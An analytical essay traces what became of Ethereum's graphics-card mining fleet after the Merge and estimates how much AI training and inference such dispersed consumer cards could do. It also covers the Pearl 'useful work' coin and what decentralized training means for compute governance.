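Bitcoin News' *Hive Digital Buys 96 Nvidia GPUs* (2023) reports that 2,600 of Hive's cards, or 7% of its fleet, were working with HPC platforms late in 2023, more than a year after the Merge. Hive planned to raise that number to 2,800 by the end of the year and 4,800 after an expansion in January. It expected the 2,800 to bring in more than $15 million a year if customers rented all of them all the time. That is at least 61 cents per card per hour, although the estimate may include some of the 96 new H100s. An RTX 3070 mining Ethereum just before the Merge earned about 6.5 cents an hour, so Hive had a strong incentive to convert more cards if it could find customers for them. Hive's best cards, however, were professional models that few other miners owned.

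Bloomberg reports that Hut 8's HPC business brought in $16.9 million in 2022, about 11% of the company's revenue. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that former miners were already earning tens of millions from HPC and AI. But Hut 8 had bought five HPC data centres that year, as its chief executive, Jaime Leverton, reminded investors in Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 Mining Corp. (NASDAQ:HUT) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, and these centres already had customers.

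Hut 8 earned $4.5 million from high-performance computing in the third quarter of 2023, about 2% more than the $4.4 million it earned in the same quarter of 2022, which was almost over when the Merge happened. That revenue should have grown more if the company's mining cards had found much paid work in the meantime.

At least some of Hut 8's machines were suited to work other than mining. TechPowerUp published a supplier's announcement of servers that held either four of Nvidia's mining-only cards or four A100s. In August 2022, according to Blockworks, Hut 8 installed 180 Nvidia cards that mined ether but could later do AI work or visual effects. Leverton told Bloomberg that the idea was to take the investment in mining infrastructure and "convert it to new cards and workloads". Under that plan, Hut 8 would keep the building and its power supply but replace the old cards. Kiffer and colleagues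 note that both companies reported major losses after the Merge.

Hive and Hut 8 were too small to affect the total. Northern Data, a German company, agreed in August 2021 to buy about 223,000 AMD and Nvidia cards in more than 24,000 servers, according to AIwire's *Northern Data Acquires Server Systems with Some 223,000 GPUs from Block.one* (2021). If all of them were mining Ethereum a year later, they made up 1.3% of the mining fleet, far more than Hive and Hut 8 together. One such owner could have more cards than all the conversions that can be documented, so the figures for Hive and Hut 8 are a poor basis for estimating what happened to the rest.

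### What CoreWeave took with it from mining

CoreWeave is the best-known company to have moved from Ethereum to AI. According to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, its founders bought their first graphics card in 2016 and mined a block with it on a pool table in a Manhattan office. They filled a New Jersey garage with more cards, and at one point ran the largest Ethereum mining operation in the United States. By 2025 CoreWeave was preparing to go public, with revenue of $1.9 billion in 2024.

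CoreWeave reused mining cards, but mostly ones that a crash before the Merge had made cheap. *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025) describes the founders raising money to buy cards from struggling miners after an earlier slump, in 2019. The company also had outside customers before the Merge, and one of the first wanted to run the AI model behind a text adventure game. These dates don't support the claim in TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave's AI Pivot Paid Off* (2026) that the Merge turned surplus graphics cards into the company's "launchpad".

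The company's share prospectus shows how small the mining business was. In 2022 it earned $9.7 million from Ethereum, 61% of its revenue of $15.8 million, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*. A rough limit on the number of cards follows:

1. Just before the Merge, miners earned about 2.5 cents a day per MH/s. Over the 257 days of mining in 2022, that comes to about $6.50 per MH/s.
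2. Dividing $9.7 million by $6.50 gives 1.5 TH/s.
3. At 47 MH/s per card, this would take about 32,000 cards.

CoreWeave probably mined with fewer than 32,000 cards, because ether had been worth much more at the start of the year. At the fleet's average resale value of $423, 32,000 cards would have been worth about $13.5 million. In 2024 alone, CoreWeave invested $8.7 billion in equipment, property and software, and borrowed about $7 billion, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). Selling all its mining cards would have paid for less than 0.2% of that year's investment.

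CoreWeave mainly kept the experience and contacts it had gained from mining. It already knew how to run large numbers of graphics cards, and Runtime reports that CoreWeave's partnership with Nvidia helped it get scarce new chips just as mining ended. In 2023 it rented out H100s along with older, cheaper models, which may have included some cards from its mining days. It is less clear whether the company reused its mining sites. It had data centres in New Jersey, Las Vegas and Chicago at the time, and only New Jersey matches what is known about where it mined.

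In *From ASICs to GPUs*, Luxor's marketing director, Philpot, similarly says that miners moving to AI can reuse their power contracts, cooling and experience running remote sites, but need new machines and networks. They also need a sales department, because a mining pool pays for any hashrate it receives, while an AI server earns nothing until somebody rents it. Philpot was writing in 2026 for Bitcoin miners, but the need to find customers applies equally to people with graphics cards.

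### Renting out single cards

Individual owners could reach customers through rental marketplaces. Vast.ai lets people rent out their machines by the hour, and Salad pays gamers to run other companies' jobs on their computers. Kiffer and colleagues mention miners who did this but do not estimate how many. The only firm count of former mining cards rented out through intermediaries is the 2,600 that Hive had placed with HPC platforms, and those belonged to a company rather than individual owners.

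A marketplace's own total would not show how many former mining cards were being rented, because it would include cards that had never mined and might include cards that nobody was renting. Bitpro, the mining-hardware broker, told Bloomberg that 5 to 15% of mining cards could be reused for AI and related work, which is 0.9 to 2.6 million cards for a fleet of 17 million. That estimate covers how many cards were suitable for such work, not how many were actually reused.

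### Did the electricity go to Bitcoin?

Farms that switched off their graphics cards could reuse their buildings, cooling and power contracts for Bitcoin machines. Hive had been preparing for this since 2020 by buying Bitcoin sites in Canada. Before the Merge, it sold ether to pay for new Bitcoin ASICs, reducing its holdings from 25,000 to 5,100 coins.

David Rosenthal, who writes DSHR's Blog, argued that this happened on a large scale. Ethereum's supporters said that the Merge had cut the network's energy use by more than 99%, which was true of Ethereum itself. Rosenthal asked how far it had cut the energy use of cryptocurrencies as a whole, and arrived at about 35% of what Ethereum had used:

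1. Before the Merge, Ethereum mining used about half as much power as Bitcoin mining.
2. About 75% of Ethereum mining had stopped a month later, which freed power equal to 37.5% of Bitcoin's.
3. Bitcoin's hashrate rose by about 20%, starting some 12 days after the Merge, so its power use rose by 20% as well.
4. The net fall was 17.5% of Bitcoin's former power use, or 35% of Ethereum's.

The arithmetic is right, and it can be written as one formula:

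net fall = share of Ethereum mining that stopped − (Bitcoin's growth due to the Merge ÷ Ethereum's power as a fraction of Bitcoin's)

With Rosenthal's numbers, this is 0.75 − (0.20 ÷ 0.5) = 0.35. The second step uses the same count of continuing miners, which is supported by the hashrate of other coins. The evidence for the other two inputs is much weaker.

Rosenthal took the first figure, that Ethereum used half as much power as Bitcoin, from a Bloomberg report and introduced it with an "if". That looks too high. McDonald and Cambridge both put Ethereum at 2.44 GW, and Gregable quotes 23 million MWh a year, which is 2.6 GW. Bitcoin's hashrate was then about 220 million TH/s. If every Bitcoin machine had been as efficient as Bitmain's Antminer S19 Pro, a good model at the time that used about 30 joules per trillion guesses, the network would have drawn 6.6 GW. At a more typical 45 joules,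 it would have drawn 9.9 GW. Ethereum therefore used between 25% and 37% as much power as Bitcoin.

Correcting only this input strengthens Rosenthal's case, because a 20% rise in Bitcoin mining then takes up far more of the power that Ethereum freed. If Ethereum used a quarter as much power as Bitcoin, the rise would have absorbed slightly more than Ethereum freed.

The third step fails. Bitcoin's difficulty, which averages out luck in finding blocks over two weeks, rose by only 13.6%. More importantly, Rosenthal attributes the whole increase to the Merge, but the Bloomberg article he quotes also mentions cooler weather, which meant large miners had to switch off less often. In the same article, Ethan Vera of Luxor estimated that about 4% of Bitcoin's computing power had moved over from Ethereum mining in those two weeks, equal to about 4.5% of its computing power before the increase.

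| Ethereum's power as a fraction of Bitcoin's | Bitcoin growth due to the Merge | Net fall, as a share of Ethereum's former power |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 20% | 35% (Rosenthal) |
| One half | 4.5% | 66% |
| One quarter | 20% | None (a rise of 5%) |
| One quarter | 13.6% | 21% |
| One quarter | 4.5% | 57% |

With Vera's estimate and the more realistic power figures, the net fall was around 60%. Bitcoin miners took over about 0.3 to 0.45 GW of the 1.8 GW that Ethereum's miners had freed. That is a sixth to a quarter, compared with more than half in Rosenthal's estimate. Vera's figure is an informed guess and covers only two weeks, and more farms may have switched later, after buying and installing Bitcoin machines. The power needed for each added unit of Bitcoin hashrate is also uncertain, since old machines brought back into use draw more than the average and new ones less. People who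 had mined at home could hardly pass their electricity on to a Bitcoin farm, which is another reason to doubt that most of the freed power went to Bitcoin.

### Destinations of the cards

The table starts from a fleet of 17 million cards in early September 2022. Its rows can overlap because a card could be stored and later sold, or sold to someone who rented it out.

| Destination | Best estimate | Quality of the evidence |
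|---|---|---|
| Still mining other coins in March 2023 | 0.4–1.6 million | Fair. Ledgers give the hashrate, but the ASICs' share is uncertain. |
| Kept in the gaming computer where the card had mined alone | 0.7–2 million | Weak. The number comes from one pool's workers in 2021 and assumes that owners kept their cards. |
| Sold on eBay by the end of November 2022 | About 19,000 above the earlier pace | Good for total sales of the listed models, weak for how many had mined. |
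| Sold elsewhere | Unknown, probably millions | Weak. Owners had a strong incentive to sell, and reports describe bulk sales in China, without totals. |
| AI and other computing at Hive | 2,600 in late 2023 | Good. The company published the count. |
| AI and other computing at other firms | Unknown | Poor. Hut 8's flat revenue suggests few, but larger private fleets could change the total. |
| Rented out by individuals | Unknown | Poor. There are anecdotes but no counts. |
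| Stored or scrapped | Unknown | Poor. One repair shop inferred storage from broken cards. |
| All unknown destinations together | 13–16 million | Fair as a remainder, since it depends mainly on the size of the fleet. |

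## How much AI work dispersed graphics cards can do

Ethereum's mining fleet suggests an argument about AI:

1. Millions of capable graphics cards exist outside large data centres.
2. Open payment can gather them without one company owning them all.
3. The cards can do AI work.
4. Software can coordinate them over ordinary internet connections.

If all four statements are true, someone could assemble a lot of AI computing power outside the big data centres. We know from Ethereum mining that the first two were true in 2022, when about 17 million cards were mining just before the Merge. Mining provides little evidence about the other two, because a miner's cards worked separately and needed very little data from the internet.

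### What fits on a mining card

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and a card has to hold them in its memory to work at full speed. Most mining cards had between 6 and 12 GB. The largest models fit when the card only runs a finished model, which takes the least memory. Training one from scratch takes the most because the card also stores the latest corrections to the parameters and a record of earlier corrections.

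In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives memory figures for training a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Each layer took up 2.4 GB, plus about 0.8 GB of corrections, or 16 bytes per parameter in total. The table applies that figure to a typical card and a typical rig, leaving a quarter of the memory free for working data.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | Largest model on one 8 GB card | Largest model on a six-card rig |
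|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model stored at 4 bits | 0.5 | 12 billion parameters | 72 billion |
| Running a model stored at 16 bits | 2 | 3 billion | 18 billion |
| Training from scratch | 16 | 0.4 billion | 2.3 billion |

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model using new examples, is harder for these cards than running a model but easier than training one from scratch. A common method stores the model's parameters at 4 bits each, leaves them unchanged, and trains only a small set of added ones, so a card that can run a model with several billion parameters can often fine-tune it too.

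The rest of a mining rig was poorly suited to AI. The computer was minimal, and each card usually connected to it through a single PCIe lane, which carried at most about 1 GB/s, a sixteenth of what the same card could get in a gaming computer. By Snewin's figures, chips within a data-centre server exchange data at about 1 TB/s.

The low-bandwidth links matter little for running a model, because cards that share a model pass each other only a few kilobytes for each token, the word fragment a language model reads or writes. Memory bandwidth is usually the main limit, since a card serving a single user has to read the whole model from memory for every token it writes. An RTX 3070 reads 448 GB/s, so it could write at most 112 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits.

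Ethash favoured cards that could read memory quickly, which is also what running a model requires. Just before the Merge, the graphics cards were reading about 6.4 × 10^18 bytes per second, as much as 1.9 million H100s can at their rated 3.35 TB/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the fleet equalled only about 350,000 H100s. An H100 can make up much of the difference by serving many users each time it reads the model, but this takes memory that mining cards lack. Even so, running small models is the AI work that suited the fleet best.

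Bitpro estimated that 5 to 15% of mining cards could be retooled for AI and related work, but did not publish its criteria. The estimate seems too low for running small models, which an 8 GB card can do, though owners of older AMD cards would struggle to find software. It is a reasonable starting point for training, where memory and fast matrix units matter more.

### Why ordinary training fails over home internet

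In the simplest way of spreading out a training run, every machine has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. After every batch, the machines average their corrections, called gradients, and only then continue. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps):

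1. Each machine sends and receives a 32-bit gradient for every parameter, which is 2 × 671 billion × 32 = 4.3 × 10^13 bits.
2. At 60 Mbps, that takes about 8 days.
3. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 updates.
4. At 8 days each, the updates would take more than 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo lets each machine work through many batches alone before the machines compare results. In tests, machines went up to 500 batches between comparisons with only a small loss in the model's performance. Comparing that rarely would cut the 5,000 years to about 10, and also sending 4-bit gradients instead of 32-bit ones would cut it to a little over one. Other methods send only the most important gradients, or send some of them while the cards are still computing.

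However, every machine must still hold the whole model in memory. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained this way, would take up 160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so the machines in that run must have been servers with several large chips rather than gaming computers. Training on mining cards would require splitting the model itself among them.

One way to split a model across cards is to give each card a few layers. A card processes some text, passes the result to the card with the next layers, and later gets corrections back from it. Each card then has to exchange gradients only for its own layers. An 8 GB card that trains 0.4 billion parameters could exchange its 32-bit gradients in about 7 minutes at 60 Mbps, which is short enough to do once or twice an hour.

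Sending results between layers is now the bottleneck. In Snewin's example, a 4,096-token text produces 67 MB of data at every handover. An RTX 3070 running at 30% of its 16-bit rating would need about 0.8 seconds to do its share of the training on that text, but 11 seconds to send the data forward and the corrections back at 100 Mbps. Pluralis, the company Snewin writes for, found a way to compress this data a hundredfold by restricting what each layer can pass on. This cuts the sending time to 0.1 seconds, so the card spends most of its time computing.

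Communication takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data it sends but quadruples the arithmetic.

Training with many separate copies also wastes computing power in a way that faster connections cannot fix. Epoch AI reports that going from one copy to eight under DiLoCo is equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need six times as many operations as a data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested this rule with anywhere near 10,000 copies.

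### Seventeen hundred consumer cards

Pluralis has come closest to training a model on something like the mining fleet. In a public run, it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards around the world, some with connections as slow as 80 Mbps. The mining fleet had about 10,000 times as many cards.

Much of the engineering dealt with unreliable participants. Cards could drop out at any time, and some averaged their gradients with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let training continue with partial averages and occasionally did extra averaging to make the copies match more closely. A newcomer had to download 2.4 GB per layer before it could help, which took about 4 minutes at 80 Mbps, and had to start again if it fell more than five rounds behind.

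Differences in speed between cards caused another problem. An RTX 3090 processed a batch in 0.04 to 0.07 seconds, while a T4, an older Nvidia server card, took 0.25 to 0.35 seconds. The software originally gave newly joined cards work first to measure their speed, but the whole run slowed down when slow cards kept joining and leaving. Pluralis therefore moved newly joined cards to the back of the queue.

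The run shows that cards can be coordinated over home internet, but not that this would work with a thousand times as many. The T4 also has 16 GB of memory and the RTX 3090 has 24 GB, two or three times as much as a typical mining card.

Runs that did not depend on consumer cards have been larger. The largest that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest network then active was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training a 72-billion-parameter model at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

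The compute used in decentralized training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. That pace extrapolates to about 10^25 FLOP for the largest decentralized run of 2026.

### A training run on the mining fleet

Suppose the owners of suitable mining cards had spent 100 days training one model instead of mining. The result depends on five quantities:

training achieved = nominal capacity × suitable share × utilization × time ÷ efficiency loss

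Utilization is the share of a card's rated speed used for useful arithmetic. The high case here is 30%, which Epoch AI assumes for a data centre. INTELLECT-1 spent 7 minutes synchronizing for every 38 minutes of computing, which alone would reduce 30% to 25%. Slower links and dropouts would reduce it further. The efficiency losses follow the DiLoCo rule for 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 copies of the model.

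| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal 16-bit capacity (FLOP/s) | 2.9 × 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^20 |
| Suitable share (Bitpro) | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Utilization | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| FLOP in 100 days | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Efficiency loss | 9-fold | 6-fold | 4-fold |
| Equivalent data-centre training (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

In the middle case, 1.7 million cards form 10,000 groups of 170, and each group can hold a model of about 68 billion parameters. Their total training compute is about half of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released six months after the Merge. In theory, the suitable cards could have trained a model not far behind the best of the time, but most of the methods needed did not exist yet.

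At 30% utilization, a leading data centre of late 2025 could do 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and Colossus 2, at its projected size for July 2026, could do 5.6 × 10^27. The middle case is 0.2 to 0.4% of these totals. The table's share may be too low, because the suitable cards would be faster than average. If they were all RTX 3080s, the high case would rise to about 10^26 FLOP, or 2 to 4% of what those data centres could do.

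Anyone who wanted the cards for AI work would also have had to outbid Ethereum, which was paying its miners $22.1 million a day. A tenth of that for 100 days is $221 million. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) cites an estimate of $300 million for training GPT-4, so the cards would not have been a cheap alternative. After the Merge, the owners would have accepted much less, but running 1.7 million RTX 3070s at their rated 220 W for 100 days would still have used about $90 million of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

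### What Ethereum adds to Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI used two precedents to judge how large decentralized training could become. At their peak, the computers of Folding@home's volunteers could have done 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners had about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money could build a gigawatt data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded from these precedents that the largest decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

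Unlike Folding@home and Bitcoin, Ethereum paid people to gather hardware that could do AI work. Folding@home did not pay its volunteers, so it is weak evidence of how much hardware payment could attract. Bitcoin did pay, but its ASICs cannot do AI work, so Epoch AI had to convert their cost into the AI chips the same money would buy.

Under the same generous assumptions as the Folding@home and Bitcoin estimates, with 30% utilization and no other deductions, the mining fleet could have done 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 40 times the Folding@home figure and a third of the Bitcoin one. Excluding unsuitable cards and assuming lower utilization reduces the fleet's throughput to between 1.5 × 10^18 and 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 2 to 20 times Templar's. Ethereum's example therefore supports much less growth than Epoch AI's range, unless payment attracts new hardware chosen for AI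 rather than cards people already own.

### Pearl, a coin mined with AI arithmetic

In 2026 a new cryptocurrency tested whether mining payments could buy AI work directly. Pearl launched on 27 April, according to Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*. Its miners multiply matrices, as AI models do, and the method comes from Komargodski and Weinstein:

1. The miner chooses any two matrices.
2. Software computes random-looking noise from them and adds it to both.
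3. The card multiplies the noisy matrices block by block and scrambles the intermediate results into numbers. A number below a threshold wins, as in Ethereum.
4. Software removes the effect of the noise, leaving the product of the original matrices.

If the matrices came from an AI model that a customer was using, the same computation would run the model and earn coins. The noise has a simple structure, so removing it takes far less work than the multiplication. In the designers' tests on layers from large language models, the whole procedure took 8 to 34% longer than Nvidia's standard software for multiplying matrices.

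But miners don't have to choose useful matrices. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, wrote a mining program that used random ones, and a pool accepted 44 of its results. Basu also searched the most popular mining program for text associated with AI software and found none. While running, the program used 2.7 to 3.7 GB of memory and less than 30% of the card's memory bandwidth, unlike a running language model. Text can be hidden in a program, so the search alone proves little, but the memory measurements and the accepted random results are consistent with it.

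Basu estimated that Pearl's network was as fast as about 320,000 RTX 3090s, drew 112 MW and produced no useful AI output. At 8-bit precision, that many RTX 3090s would match about 46,000 H100s. Payment open to anyone had attracted this much computing power within about five weeks.

The estimate of no useful output is better supported for ordinary miners than for the whole network. Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, offers a discounted version of Google's Gemma model in partnership with Pearl. Basu argues that Together AI runs the model on its own chips, separately from the mining network, and that coins only subsidize the price. Philpot and Luke James of Tom's Hardware both write that the service produces mining proofs from real use. If they are right, a small part of Pearl's work was useful, but it ran on a company's servers. The model has 31 billion parameters, too many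 to fit on an 8 GB card even if each is stored in 4 bits.

Pearl Research Labs, the company behind the coin, does not seem to have answered Basu directly, and Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (2026) includes no response from the company. Komargodski and Weinstein's paper comes closest to a defence. They state openly that miners choose their own matrices, and they count a computation as useful only if someone is willing to pay for it, so by their definition the network is short of customers.

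Miners would still have an incentive to cheat if there were more customers. Basu estimates that running a real model would slow mining by 10 to 30%, so a miner with no customer earns more by using random numbers. Checking the distribution of the numbers would catch today's miners, but they could easily switch to random numbers that look more like a model's. Pluralis has a similar problem because a participant could send random gradients instead of computing real ones, and its run had only a weak check that people were using the right software. Ethereum could pay strangers safely because any computer could check a winning guess.

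### Were Pearl's cards consumer cards, and who owned them?

The 320,000 RTX 3090s are card-equivalents. Basu's sample of 8,012 workers gives a better idea of the real machines. The last column below is a new estimate based on the midpoint of each speed range, with 900 TH/s for the fastest machines.

| Worker's speed (TH/s on Pearl) | Cards with that speed | Share of workers | Share of hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
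| Under 75 | RTX 3060 to 3070 | 26% | 8% |
| 75–120 | RTX 3090, A100 | 35% | 23% |
| 120–180 | RTX 4080, 5070 Ti | 17% | 17% |
| 180–300 | RTX 4090, 5080 | 12% | 19% |
| 300–500 | RTX 5090 | 6% | 16% |
| Over 500 | H100, H200, B200 | 4% | 16% |

Data-centre chips were therefore a small share of the machines but provided about a sixth of the hashrate, and more if some workers in the second row had A100s. About two-thirds of the hashrate came from speed classes typical of cards that went on sale around or after the Merge, so Pearl did not run mainly on old Ethereum mining cards. These shares assume one card per worker, but a rig with six RTX 3070s could look like a single RTX 5090.

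The sample also covers only about 5% of the network. The pool had 21% of Pearl's hashrate, but the sampled workers belonged to its 15 largest miners and added up to about 1.2 of the network's 24 EH/s (1 EH/s is a million TH/s). They averaged about 150 TH/s each, so a network of similar machines would have had about 160,000 workers. According to Philpot, Pearl's official pool accepts only H100s and H200s, so the share of data-centre chips in the whole network is uncertain.

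Philpot and James say the early rush used mostly rented cloud cards. Basu's evidence comes from Vast.ai, where the share of budget cards in use rose from 57% to 94% and their prices rose by 38%. Prices for data-centre cards rose by 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points of the budget-card price rise to Pearl.

Basu dates Pearl's launch to March and credits it with the first rise in the RTX 3090's use, from 57% to 77%, but the coin launched in late April, so that rise may have had another cause. The later jump fits Pearl better because it began after 15 May, when the popular mining program came out and Together AI announced its partnership.

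Even if miners caused the whole increase, it amounts to about 740 machines on Vast.ai by Basu's count, less than 1% of Pearl's network. Either the other rented cards were on other services, or renting was less common than the press reports suggest. No published count shows how many of Pearl's miners owned their cards.

Basu's figures on profit are also uncertain. An earlier version of the study used a coin price of $0.21 and found losses of 54 to 72%, according to its abstract, which abhinaba_ai (2026) posted online in *We spent $50 to measure Pearl's "AI mining"*. The revised version uses $0.76 and finds most cards near or above break-even. It assumes an RTX 3090 earns 0.26 coins an hour, but Basu's rented RTX 3090s earned only about 0.04 to 0.06, judging by their cost. Delayed payments from the pool may explain part of the gap.

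Pearl kept growing after the study. Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* (2026) shows 45.5 EH/s on 19 July, nearly twice Basu's figure. *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* (方, 2026) reports that most of the computing was still unpaid by late September. That month Pearl announced a version for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which should roughly double the speed of compatible hardware. The RTX 30 series has no matrix units for that format, so the change favours newer cards. EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026) gives a 7 November price more than twice Basu's, although it uses a different abbreviation for what is probably the same coin.

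### Who could see the cards at work

Researchers could count Ethereum's and Pearl's miners because both networks required published proof of work before anyone was paid, whereas private AI work leaves no such record. The record also ends when payment stops, so the destinations of 13 to 16 million former mining cards are unknown.

Epoch AI notes that many proposals to regulate AI by tracking computing power depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier, because governments can watch a few large data centres much more easily than thousands of computers. It concludes that decentralized projects limit how small a model regulators can hope to control through data centres.

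Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, consider the fears overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even if the training is spread over many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Connecting secret sites would also take enough fibre-optic cable to attract notice.

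The argument is strong for the frontier but does not apply to consumer cards. Nvidia could not tell which buyers of its gaming cards were miners, so purchase records would have been little help in finding the fleet. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave the publication Transformer a different reason not to worry about ordinary computers. He said the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Pluralis has since weakened the technical part of that claim for small models, but the middle estimate of the fleet's capacity is less than half a percent of a current frontier run, which supports Erdil's conclusion.

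It is harder to rule out training smaller models this way. The middle estimate of 10^25 FLOP is also the level above which the European Union's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A run that recruited 1.7 million cards from strangers could hardly stay secret, because newcomers need a public way to join. A single large owner would be harder to notice. Northern Data agreed to buy about 223,000 cards in 2021. At the fleet's average of 20 TFLOP/s per card and 20% utilization, they could do 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, before any efficiency loss. Northern Data announced its purchase, but a private company would not have had to. A farm of that size would still show up in its power company's records.

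Reinforcement learning could make dispersed cards more useful. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Computers can generate the attempts separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back only text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way on more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and mining cards have plenty of it. A six-card rig could hold a model the size of INTELLECT-2 at 4 bits per parameter and download a new copy in about 20 minutes at 100 Mbps.
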